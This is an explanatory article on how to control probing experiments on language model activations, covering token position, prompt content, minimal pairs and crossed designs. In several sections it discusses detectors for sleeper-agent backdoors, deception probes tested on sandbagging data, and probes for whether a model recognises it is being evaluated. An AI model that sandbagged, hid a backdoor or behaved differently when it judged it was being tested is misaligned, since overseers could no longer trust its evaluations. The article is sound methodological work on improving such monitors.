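# Controls and sample sizes for testing whether probes reveal internal states in language models

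## What a probe measures and what counts as an internal state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to predict some property, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. They keep the language model's weights fixed, run it on a set of inputs, save some of the numbers it computes, and fit the probe to those numbers. In AI safety research, they use probes as evidence that a model holds an internal state, such as a belief that a statement is false or a recognition that it is being tested. A high score can support such a claim, but it can also come from the wording of the prompts or from chance, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

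### From prompt to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which in current models is a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". By the last layer, the vector at "in" must carry everything the model needs to give "Louisiana" a high probability as the next token.

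Each layer does two things. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

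$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the vector at one layer for one token. Information flows only from left to right, so the activation at token $t$ depends on tokens 1 to $t$ and on nothing after them, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. In "Penguins can fly", the activation at "Penguins" holds no trace of the claim about flying.

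Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. She collects true statements ("Paris is the capital of France") and false ones ("Penguins can fly"), runs the model on each, and saves the activation of the final token at one layer. The token she chooses is the read position. A linear probe then converts the activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

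Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single number. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. In a toy model whose activations have two entries, training might yield $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -0.8$. If the Paris sentence produces the activation $(1.1, 0.3)$, the sum is 1.7 and $p$ is about 0.85. If the penguin sentence produces $(-0.6, 0.5)$, the sum is −1.5 and $p$ is about 0.18.

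The difference-in-means direction does a similar job without any fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}.$$

The score of a new activation is its dot product with $d$.

Researchers often grade either kind of probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not require a cut-off between "true" and "false".

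A probe's score on its training examples means little, because a linear probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can usually separate them perfectly, whatever the labels. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out data, which they did not use to fit the probe. When they have few examples, they can use five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. How they divide the examples matters. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of whether models report states that experimenters induce in them, holds out whole tasks, so that no task appears in both the training and test data.

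### From grammar to beliefs

Probing is older than current language models. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Xing Shi and colleagues applied the method to the internal representations of a translation system in 2016, and other groups soon applied it to sentence representations and computer vision. These researchers wanted to know what the opaque vectors contained, and labels for grammar were already available.

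Belinkov's formal description of the framework explains why results are hard to interpret. A probe's score depends on the probe, the dataset used to train it, the original model, and that model's training data. In his example, a probe scores 87.8, but nobody can say whether that is high or low without a comparison. Early papers took good scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms.

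The problem got worse when researchers moved from probing for grammar to probing for beliefs. An annotator can tell whether "love" is a noun by reading the sentence, but whether a model believes the sentence is a fact about the model, which no annotator can observe directly. Researchers usually label statements by whether they are true and hope that the model's beliefs match.

### Why the text already holds the label

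Probing faces a more basic difficulty, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put in mathematical form. They treat a probe as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $T$ and activations $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the activations are known. An unmodified model with fixed weights computes $R$ from the text $S$ by a deterministic function, $R = f(S)$. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no such function can add information:

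$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;f(S)).$$

If different texts always give different activations, $f$ has an inverse. Applying the inequality again, to that inverse, gives $I(T;f(S)) \geq I(T;S)$, so the two quantities are equal. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two texts share an activation, and argued that the assumption was mild. Their model was BERT, an older design that reads a sentence in both directions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since studied the left-to-right models behind today's chatbots in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). They proved that, under standard random initialisation and gradient-descent training, different prompts give different last-token activations with probability one. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models,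 and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations. The inequality would hold even if some texts did share an activation, because the activations could only lose information.

Before a model generates any text, its activations contain no information about the input that isn't already in the prompt. An ideal classifier with unlimited data and computing power could predict from the prompt alone any label that a probe predicts from those activations, so the claim that "the probe reads a state, not the text" is, taken literally, false of any ordinary probing experiment.

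Most replies to the argument start from the fact that real classifiers are not ideal. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a document with its encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the original. The paper therefore prefers to measure usable information, which counts only what a specified family of classifiers can extract. For linear probes, activations can hold far more usable information than raw text because the model's processing has made the property easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves conceded that probing might really be about ease of extraction, but they left others to define it. A year later, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) offered a measure that accounts for how much data the probe has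 seen. Under this measure, processing can add information, but it can also hurt prediction. With very few examples, the probe overfit BERT's large vectors and predicted worse than a guess based on label frequencies.

### What "internal state" can still mean

Ease of extraction justifies probing as a method, but a variable that is easy to extract from an activation is not necessarily an internal state. Prompt length, for example, may be easy to extract, but it is not a belief. An internal state, as used here, is a variable that the model computes and that affects what the model does. It must be able to differ between models or between runs given the same visible text, and it must not reduce to a simple surface feature such as length or vocabulary.

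Suppose two models read "Penguins can fly", and one of them was trained on almost no biology. The text and its truth value are the same for both, but the models may compute different things about the sentence and give different answers when a user asks. The word "belief" should refer to that difference. The information-theoretic bound doesn't rule out such a difference, because it covers one model with fixed weights. The bound also stops applying under steering, in which an experimenter directly changes the activations by adding a vector during the run. For a positive control, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* combines steering with a fixed text, the model's own unsteered answer, so that only the internal state carries the label.

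Philosophers have reached similar definitions. Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a tag that the model attaches to a sentence and then uses to work out its output. They propose four criteria for calling such a tag belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The tag should be accurate where the model can be expected to have true beliefs, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subject areas, and used by the model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Jacqueline Harding's related criterion, that the system must use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects to tying the criterion to one task, because a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks.

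### Four claims of rising strength

Researchers who report a high probe score may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the label can be decoded from the model's activations, that the decoding doesn't depend only on surface features of the text, that the probe transfers to new formats and topics, or that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

Decodability requires only that a probe score reliably above chance on held-out data. This is a low bar because activations preserve the text, and Belinkov notes that probes extract significant information even from networks with randomised weights. Decodability can still be enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger. The detector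 was a difference-in-means direction computed from pairs of short prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, which is a strong result for an alarm whatever the mechanism behind it.

To show that a probe detects more than surface features, a study needs a text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same labels using only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses features such as the year a question mentions, its length and its keywords, and credits the probe only with its margin over that baseline. That margin can disappear, as it did in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which tested probes that seemed to predict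 whether a model's written conclusions were correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probes. The simple features' lead grew when labels from two judge models replaced the original keyword-based ones, reaching 0.947 to 0.818 under strict grading on a 4-billion-parameter model. The models failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are easy to see in the text.

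Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate what the activations add, because they may hold exactly the aspects of the label that the baseline misses. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing addresses this by training one probe on the baseline features alone and another on the baseline features and activations together. The difference between these two probes' scores measures what the activations add to the baseline.

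Several probes for truth have failed to transfer to new kinds of statements. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy on statements that Herrmann and Levinstein noticed contained no negations. When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data. A text-only baseline is still needed when a probe passes a transfer test. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the keyword-based labels created a false signal that survived transfer.

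The definition of an internal state requires that the model use the encoded information, which is the hardest part to show. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property varied as random noise, unrelated to the task. Probes still recovered the property from the models well above chance. A probe score therefore cannot establish use, which has to be tested by changing the activations and observing the output. Belinkov's review reports mixed results from such interventions. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and this improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes had decoded with high accuracy, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily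 drop much. Barez and colleagues point out that such a null result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

A high score has at least five explanations that require no internal state:

- Position: the researchers read different tokens in the two conditions, and the probe tells the tokens apart.
- Content: the prompts in one condition differ in topic, length or vocabulary, and the probe detects that difference.
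- Probe flexibility: the probe has enough free weights to learn the labelling by itself, a possibility that researchers check with control tasks, which have random labels.
- Chance: with few examples and many layers to try, some probe will score well by luck.
- Choice of wording: the direction belongs to the particular template that created the condition, a possibility that the title of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) states outright.

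## Reading every condition at the same token position

If researchers unknowingly read different kinds of token in two conditions, a probe can score perfectly whether or not the model has the state they are looking for.

### What else an activation carries

The running total that makes up an activation begins with the token itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the total for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ as

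$$h_{\ell,t} = e(x_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_{k,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_{k,t}\right).$$

The first term, $e(x_t)$, is the embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer runs. The word "today" has the same embedding in every prompt. Later layers can cancel the embedding but may not do so completely, and a probe can identify the token from even a small remainder.

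A probe that relies on token identity can still score well on held-out data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probes predict facts about a word's spelling, partly from the activation at the word's last token. The researchers tested them on new words, but a new word can end in the same token as a training word, as "jogging" and "hugging" might. Part of the score may therefore come from recognising the token. Splitting the data by token as well as by word would show how much.

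Activations can also encode a token's position in the text. Attention at token 55 can draw on 55 tokens, while attention at token 41 can draw on only 41. Some older models also add a position vector to every embedding, while most current ones build the distance between tokens into attention.

Chat templates can also change which token comes last. Chat models expect a conversation in a fixed format, in which special tokens open and close each turn and name the speaker. Software adds these tokens to the researcher's text, so "the last token" means different things in different studies. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), it is generally a punctuation mark. Sadeghi and Becker used no template and read the last token of the text itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied each model's template before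 reading the last token, which can then be a template token.

### Two prompts that end in different words

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested. She takes 100 tasks of equal length and words each prompt in two ways. The ordinary version has 41 tokens and ends with "today", as in "I need this today". The test version has 55 tokens and ends with "answer", as in "we will grade your answer". She uses no chat template and probes the last token, which is token 41 in the ordinary version and token 55 in the test version.

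Suppose also that the model registers nothing about testing. In a toy model with two-entry activations, let the embedding of "today" be (1.0, 0.2) and that of "answer" be (0.2, 0.9), and let the layers add a vector that depends only on the task. Both conditions contain the same tasks, so the task vectors cancel when she subtracts the averages, and the difference-in-means direction is

$$d = (1.0, 0.2) - (0.2, 0.9) = (0.8, -0.7).$$

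For any one task, the ordinary version outscores the test version by $d \cdot d = 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13$. If the tasks shift the score by less than that, every ordinary prompt outscores every test prompt and the AUROC is 1, but the probe is detecting the word "today".

Cross-validation won't reveal the mistake, even if she holds out whole tasks, because the held-out prompts still end in one of the same two words. In a real model, the probe could also use any trace of position to separate token 41 from token 55. A text-only baseline that looks at the final word would also score 1. That score would be a reason to doubt the probe's result, but it wouldn't show whether the model also holds the state.

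### Making the endings match

The simplest fix is to read both conditions at the same final token. If both prompts end in a full stop, or if the researcher applies the chat template and reads its last token, the embedding term is the same in both conditions and drops out of $d$.

The activation at a shared token still carries information about the text before it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the last-layer activation of its full stop. The full stop after "today" can likewise encode the word "today". Using the same token in every condition removes differences in the token's embedding, so anything the probe finds must have arrived through attention, but it doesn't control for differences in the wording of the conditions.

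The full stops in her example now stand at tokens 42 and 56. She can equalise the lengths by adding 14 tokens to the shorter prompt or cutting 14 from the longer one. She counts with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after applying any template. If she can't edit the texts, as with real user messages, she can select pairs with the same token count or match the overall spread of lengths. Different models split the same text differently, so when Sadeghi and Becker mapped activations from one model to another, they cut sentences at word boundaries to make the last token fall on the same word in every model.

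Matching on length can support a probe's result as well as undermine it. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines whether sentence embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a sentence, encode how many propositions the sentence contains. Token count alone correlated with the right answer at 0.81, higher than two of the three probes did. On pairs of equal length, where token count is useless, a rule-based program, CPIDR, discriminated at 0.416, below the chance level of 0.5. After a statistical adjustment for token count, the correlations for the rule-based measures fell to zero or below, while the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The raw correlations had hidden both the rule-based measures' dependence on length and the information the probes added.

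Instead of relying on a single shared token, a researcher can append the same phrase, a fixed suffix, to every input. This can also improve the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, tested five suffixes on models from three families and scored the probes on held-out datasets. Adding a suffix raised the score in 110 of 120 combinations of model, reading method and suffix. With averaged activations, the mean gain was 2.1 percentage points for Gemma-4, 1.9 for Llama-3.1 and 0.6 for Qwen3.5, whose probes already scored near the maximum.

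However, the suffix may alter the state the researcher wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight chat models rate their own happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9 during ordinary conversations, and scored the same four states with probes. The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same kind of token after a normal user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. If both conditions receive the same suffix, the comparison between them is still fair, but it applies to the model after the suffix and may be a poor guide to its state beforehand.

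Freely generated answers are harder to align by token position because they differ in both words and length. A researcher can avoid this problem by writing the answer's opening words herself, which is called prefilling, and reading the activations at those words. The positive control in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* applies the same principle to a whole answer. The drawback is that the model processes words it might never have produced.

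### Comparing only within a position

Some experiments need activations from many places in a text, so researchers cannot simply give every text the same ending and read the activations there. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) needed activations from throughout a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They took the activation at each token of a chain and copied it into a second run, in which the prompt asked for only the answer. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. For each of 25 tasks and two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they trained a linear probe to predict the label.

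Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the token position. Suppose 40% of activations recover the answer at one position and 10% at another, with equally many examples at each. A probe that ranks every example from the first position above every example from the second, and does not distinguish between examples at the same position, reaches an AUROC of 0.70.

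Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this advantage with two control tasks, using probes of the same design. For the origin control, they gave all activations at a given position the same random label, regardless of question, while preserving the overall success rate. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying an activation's position in the chain. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. This preserves each position's exact success rate but breaks the link between the labels and which questions recovered, so a probe can learn only the success rates.

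| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control's scores show that a linear probe can partly read a token's place in the chain. Here, this information raised the within-position control's scores only about 0.05 above chance in LLaMA and 0.03 in Qwen. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, averaged 0.284 in LLaMA and 0.263 in Qwen against the within-position control and was positive for all 50 probes. The smallest value was 0.042, for Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real probe scored 0.524, slightly below the origin control.

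Position alone therefore can't explain most of these results, but two activations at the same position may still come from different tokens. Token 30 can be a digit in one chain and a comma in another, and perhaps digits recover more often. The shuffle also breaks the link between a label and its question, so a real probe could beat the control by using differences in question difficulty. A stricter version would compare activations that share both position and token, but this would leave far fewer examples.

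Martorell and Bianchi could hold both constant because they read template tokens. A model's rating was only weakly associated with the probe score averaged over its previous reply (0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score, across the four states). The association was stronger, between 0.09 and 0.33, at the token that opens the model's answer to the rating question. But the first reading is an average taken before the question and the second is a single token after it, so they also read the token that opens the model's next reply in the original conversation, where no rating question had intervened. The association there was between −0.02 and 0.04, so the stronger result depends on the question and not on the kind of token.

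### One token or an average

The last token of a text is the only one that can draw on all the others, which makes it the usual choice. Its weakness is that everything depends on one vector, including whatever is peculiar to that token. Averaging over tokens, or mean pooling, dilutes those peculiarities. With a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the researcher averages the activations or the raw scores:

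$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \bar{h} + b.$$

A third option, attention pooling, trains the weights of the average together with the probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three, and notes that scoring each token separately shows which words drive the result. A learned average is more flexible, but training can give more weight to whichever token reveals the condition.

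*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) contains a theorem on how strongly each input token can influence the two simpler readings. Let $A_{j,i}$ be the combined attention weight along all routes from token $i$ to token $j$, and let $K$ be a constant that depends on the model. For a text of $n$ tokens, the influence of token $i$ is at most

$$K A_{n,i} \ \text{ at the last token, and } \ \frac{K}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i} \ \text{ in the average.}$$

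Each token can affect only its own position and later ones, so the first token can contribute to all $n$ terms of the sum and the last token to just one. Averaging can therefore preserve information from early tokens that would fade by the final position. These counts are upper limits, and a token's actual influence may be much smaller.

Averaging has its own confound, because the embedding part of an averaged activation, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t e(x_t)$, depends only on how often each token occurs. In the example above, averaging would shrink the contribution of "today" to 1/41 of its former size, but it would also add contributions from "grade" and every other word that differs between the two prompts. The average also includes tokens that come before the relevant evidence, such as "Penguins" in "Penguins can fly".

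Which reading works better depends on the property. Sadeghi and Becker compared the readings for the truth of answers to questions and for the sentiment of reviews. They also tried max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the highest score. The last two columns give the change in AUROC relative to the last-token reading.

| Property | Model | Last token | Averaging | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
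| Truth | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

Averaging lowered the score for truth, significantly in two of the three models. The small gains for sentiment were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging may do no harm for sentiment because a review expresses its sentiment throughout. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaged activations produced better vectors for steering a model between languages. It gives a similar reason, that the language of a text shows throughout the text, while the last token may be only punctuation.

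For the max-pooling column, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to every token, so the losses show only that this direction doesn't transfer to other positions. A direction fitted on all tokens might have done better. They refitted the direction for averaging, so that column reflects a change in both the probe and the tokens.

The same ambiguity affects a more dramatic result. In an experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher trained deception probes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses from a dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The researcher scored the original responses, then replaced each one with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer and scored those. With activations averaged over the whole response, the replacement raised the AUROC from 0.221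 to 0.428. With only the last four tokens, it lowered the AUROC from 0.577 to 0.385. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448.

The same edit appeared to improve or worsen the probe's performance depending on which tokens were averaged. But each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the probe. Scoring both sets of tokens with both probes would do so. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which a response's label was based. Three of the four scores were below chance, so neither probe was a working deception detector.

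Reading different tokens can also reverse a probe's direction. Heidari and colleagues found this when they looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They built a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which presented a task as coming from either a real user or an evaluator. They tested it on 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten samples. When they read the last token, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of all six models. For Nemotron3-49B, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but near chance in the rest.

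When the researchers averaged the probe score over all prompt tokens, Nemotron's AUROC was about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. An AUROC that far below chance means that the two groups differ along the direction, but in the opposite order from the training pairs. The cut-off they had calibrated on two other benchmarks also gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. They concluded that the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark.

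That is weak support for a stable representation of being tested. A detector whose sign changes is usable only if the sign is known in advance, and flipping it after seeing the test labels would be cheating. The training pairs were matched on topic, style and length, but Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark prompts and user messages used for testing differ in all three. Averaging over the whole prompt gives these differences more ways to affect the score.

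Reading at a template token avoids having to choose between an arbitrary last word and an average of all words. The token is identical in every condition and often comes just before the model's answer. But a probe trained on ordinary text may not work there. Martorell and Bianchi had trained their probes on averaged responses, so they checked whether the score at the token that opens a reply correlated with the average score over the reply. The correlation was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and state, with medians between 0.32 and 0.45 for the four states. In nine of the 32, however, the score at the opening token correlated more strongly with a different probe's score on the reply than with the same probe's, so a reading labelled "interest" at that token may partly reflect some other state.

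Researchers can also give a probe activations from several positions and remove one position at a time. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes used activations from before, at and after the point where the experimenters had altered a model's reasoning. Removing any one of the three positions lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. This rules out a result that depends on a single unusual token, but not a confound that all three positions share.

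## Matching the content of the prompts

Reading activations at the same position in every prompt does not remove differences in the text. If one condition consists of exam questions and the other of chat messages, a probe can separate them by topic, layout or vocabulary alone.

Researchers can address this problem by writing pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, varying the suspect feature independently of the condition, discarding examples until the conditions match on it, or subtracting its contribution from the activations. A well-made pair removes even differences the researcher hasn't thought of, while the other methods control only for features the researcher has identified. Subtraction fails completely when the feature and the label always vary together.

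### Minimal pairs and role swaps

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the part that changes the label. The researcher who wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested could write two versions of each of her 100 tasks, one ending with "We will grade your answer." and the other with "We will print your answer." If "grade" and "print" are each one token, the two versions have the same topic, length, layout and final token.

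Pairs also make a probe more sensitive. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, took arithmetic word problems and made ten copies of each, which differed only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting the average activation of the ten copies removes everything they share:

$$\tilde{h}_{f,v} = h_{f,v} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{u=0}^{9} h_{f,u},$$

where $f$ is the problem and $v$ the digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit from the last token of the prompt, on kinds of problem it had not seen. Its accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and was higher still in a fourth, where chance is 0.10. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, managed 0.12 to 0.27 on the same material. Even with 45,000 training questions, it never exceeded 0.52. Someone who had run only the ordinary probe might have concluded that the digit was gone.

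The same method also detects irrelevant words. When Merin inserted an unrelated sentence containing a colour word, the method read the colour from the last token with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. It could also read every other token that Merin varied. In the "grade" and "print" prompts, a probe may therefore detect only the word "grade", which is the only confound left in the pair and predicts the label perfectly.

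A role swap also removes differences in vocabulary, because both prompts contain the same words in different roles, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses sentence pairs in which the doer and the undergoer of an action either stay the same or trade places, to find out whether any subset of a model's hidden units distinguishes the two cases. To study whether a model represents a message as a test, a researcher could write "Ana's messages are tests and Ben's are real requests. This message is from Ana." and then exchange "tests" and "real requests". Word counts can't distinguish these two prompts, but word order still can, so she also needs a version of each ending in "from Ben", which reverses the label. Across the four prompts, neither the word order nor the final name predicts the label alone, so a probe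 can succeed only if the activation reflects the combination.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used role swaps to test whether a model that rejects a path still represents where that path would have led. Gemma-4-31B-it read a list of rules describing a small maze with rewards and answered with its first move, A or B. The probe compared the activation just before the answer with the activations at the names of candidate locations. Within each pair of prompts, Sion swapped two labels in the rules so that a different location on the rejected branch led to a reward. The swap did not change the best move, the text of the chosen branch, the set of names or the number of times each name occurred.

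In the strictest pairs, the exchanged rules came after the tokens at which the probe read the candidates' names. The names' activations therefore had to be identical in both mazes, and Sion confirmed that they were, bit for bit. Any fixed decoder that receives only the chosen move and these activations must give the same answer for both mazes. Because the correct answers differ, it can be right about at most one of them, so its accuracy on these pairs cannot exceed 0.5. A higher score would have to come from the activation just before the answer.

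The probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557, across 141 families of related mazes. The same probe worked well on the chosen path, picking its first location out of twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886 on the same data. When the exchanged rules came before the names, so that the names' activations could also differ, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703. Sion does not treat the two orderings as a matched comparison, since they involve different sets of mazes, but a study using only the looser ordering could easily have reported a representation of the rejected path at the moment of decision.

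Sion needed several attempts to get this far. In 300 pilot mazes, the original target always coincided with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for that number. A later version had only two locations at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a decoder could identify the chosen one and name the other. This method got both members of a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe. Then the number of times each name appeared revealed the answer, until Sion lengthened the dead ends to even out the counts. Simple rule-based solvers like these take little compute, and researchers should try them on their pairs before saving any activations.

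### Crossing format with context

Pairs this closely matched are hard to write for real user messages. A crossed design is less strict because the prompts can differ in many ways, as long as the suspect feature occurs equally often in both conditions.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this to studies of evaluation awareness. Such studies often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and chat messages don't, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout. Devbunova built four groups of prompts:

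| | Evaluation | Deployment (real use) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, school science and arithmetic | ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dataset for reasoning about dialogues | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with chatbots |

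The standard probe saw only two of the groups, benchmark questions and original ShareGPT messages. Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions' distribution of length in characters, which left 1,076 prompts on each side of this main contrast but did not cover the other two groups. The activations came from the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second probe, with what Devbunova calls paired training, learned from all four groups pooled together. These are the results at layer 24:

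| Prompts classified as evaluation | Standard probe | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual turns | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as "evaluation" and failed to identify any of the MuTual turns as such, as expected if it detects benchmark layout. These rates hardly changed between layers 8 and 31. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to tone.

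In the first batch of rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes mistakenly filled in an answer, and the standard probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%, which shows that an artefact of rewriting can hide a confound as well as create one.

Devbunova concludes that paired training let the probe learn the context itself. The design supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose the four groups are equally large, and consider three imaginary probes, each of which detects exactly one thing:

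| What the probe detects | Accuracy on benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages | Accuracy on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 100% | 50% |
| Text source | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluation context | 100% | 100% |

Paired training rules out the first probe but cannot separate the other two, because every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, in original or rewritten form, and no evaluation prompt did. Rewriting keeps the topic of a request, and chatbot users ask about different topics than benchmark authors do. The test set was a random 20% of the same pool, so it contained no sources new to the probe. A random split can also put a ShareGPT message in the training set and its rewrite in the test set.

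The MuTual result is the most suspicious. The paired probe labelled all of the MuTual turns "evaluation", although an opening turn without its dialogue and question contains little to suggest a test. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. The probe also labelled as "deployment" all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that were not in its training data. Perhaps the model treats a bare harmful request as real, but a probe that had learned to recognise its training sources would also be unreliable on new ones.

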